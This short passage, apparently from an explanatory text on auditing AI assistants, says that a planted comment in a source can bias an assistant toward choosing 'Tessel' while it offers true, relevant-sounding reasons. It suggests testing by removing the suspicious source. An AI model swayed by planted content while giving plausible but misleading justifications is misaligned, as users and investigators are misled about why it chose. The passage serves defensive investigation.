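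An explanation that mentions a suspicious label or page is a useful lead, which investigators can test by removing that source and seeing whether the answer changes. A sensible explanation is very weak evidence that an answer is unbiased, because a planted comment can make an assistant select true and relevant reasons for choosing Tessel.
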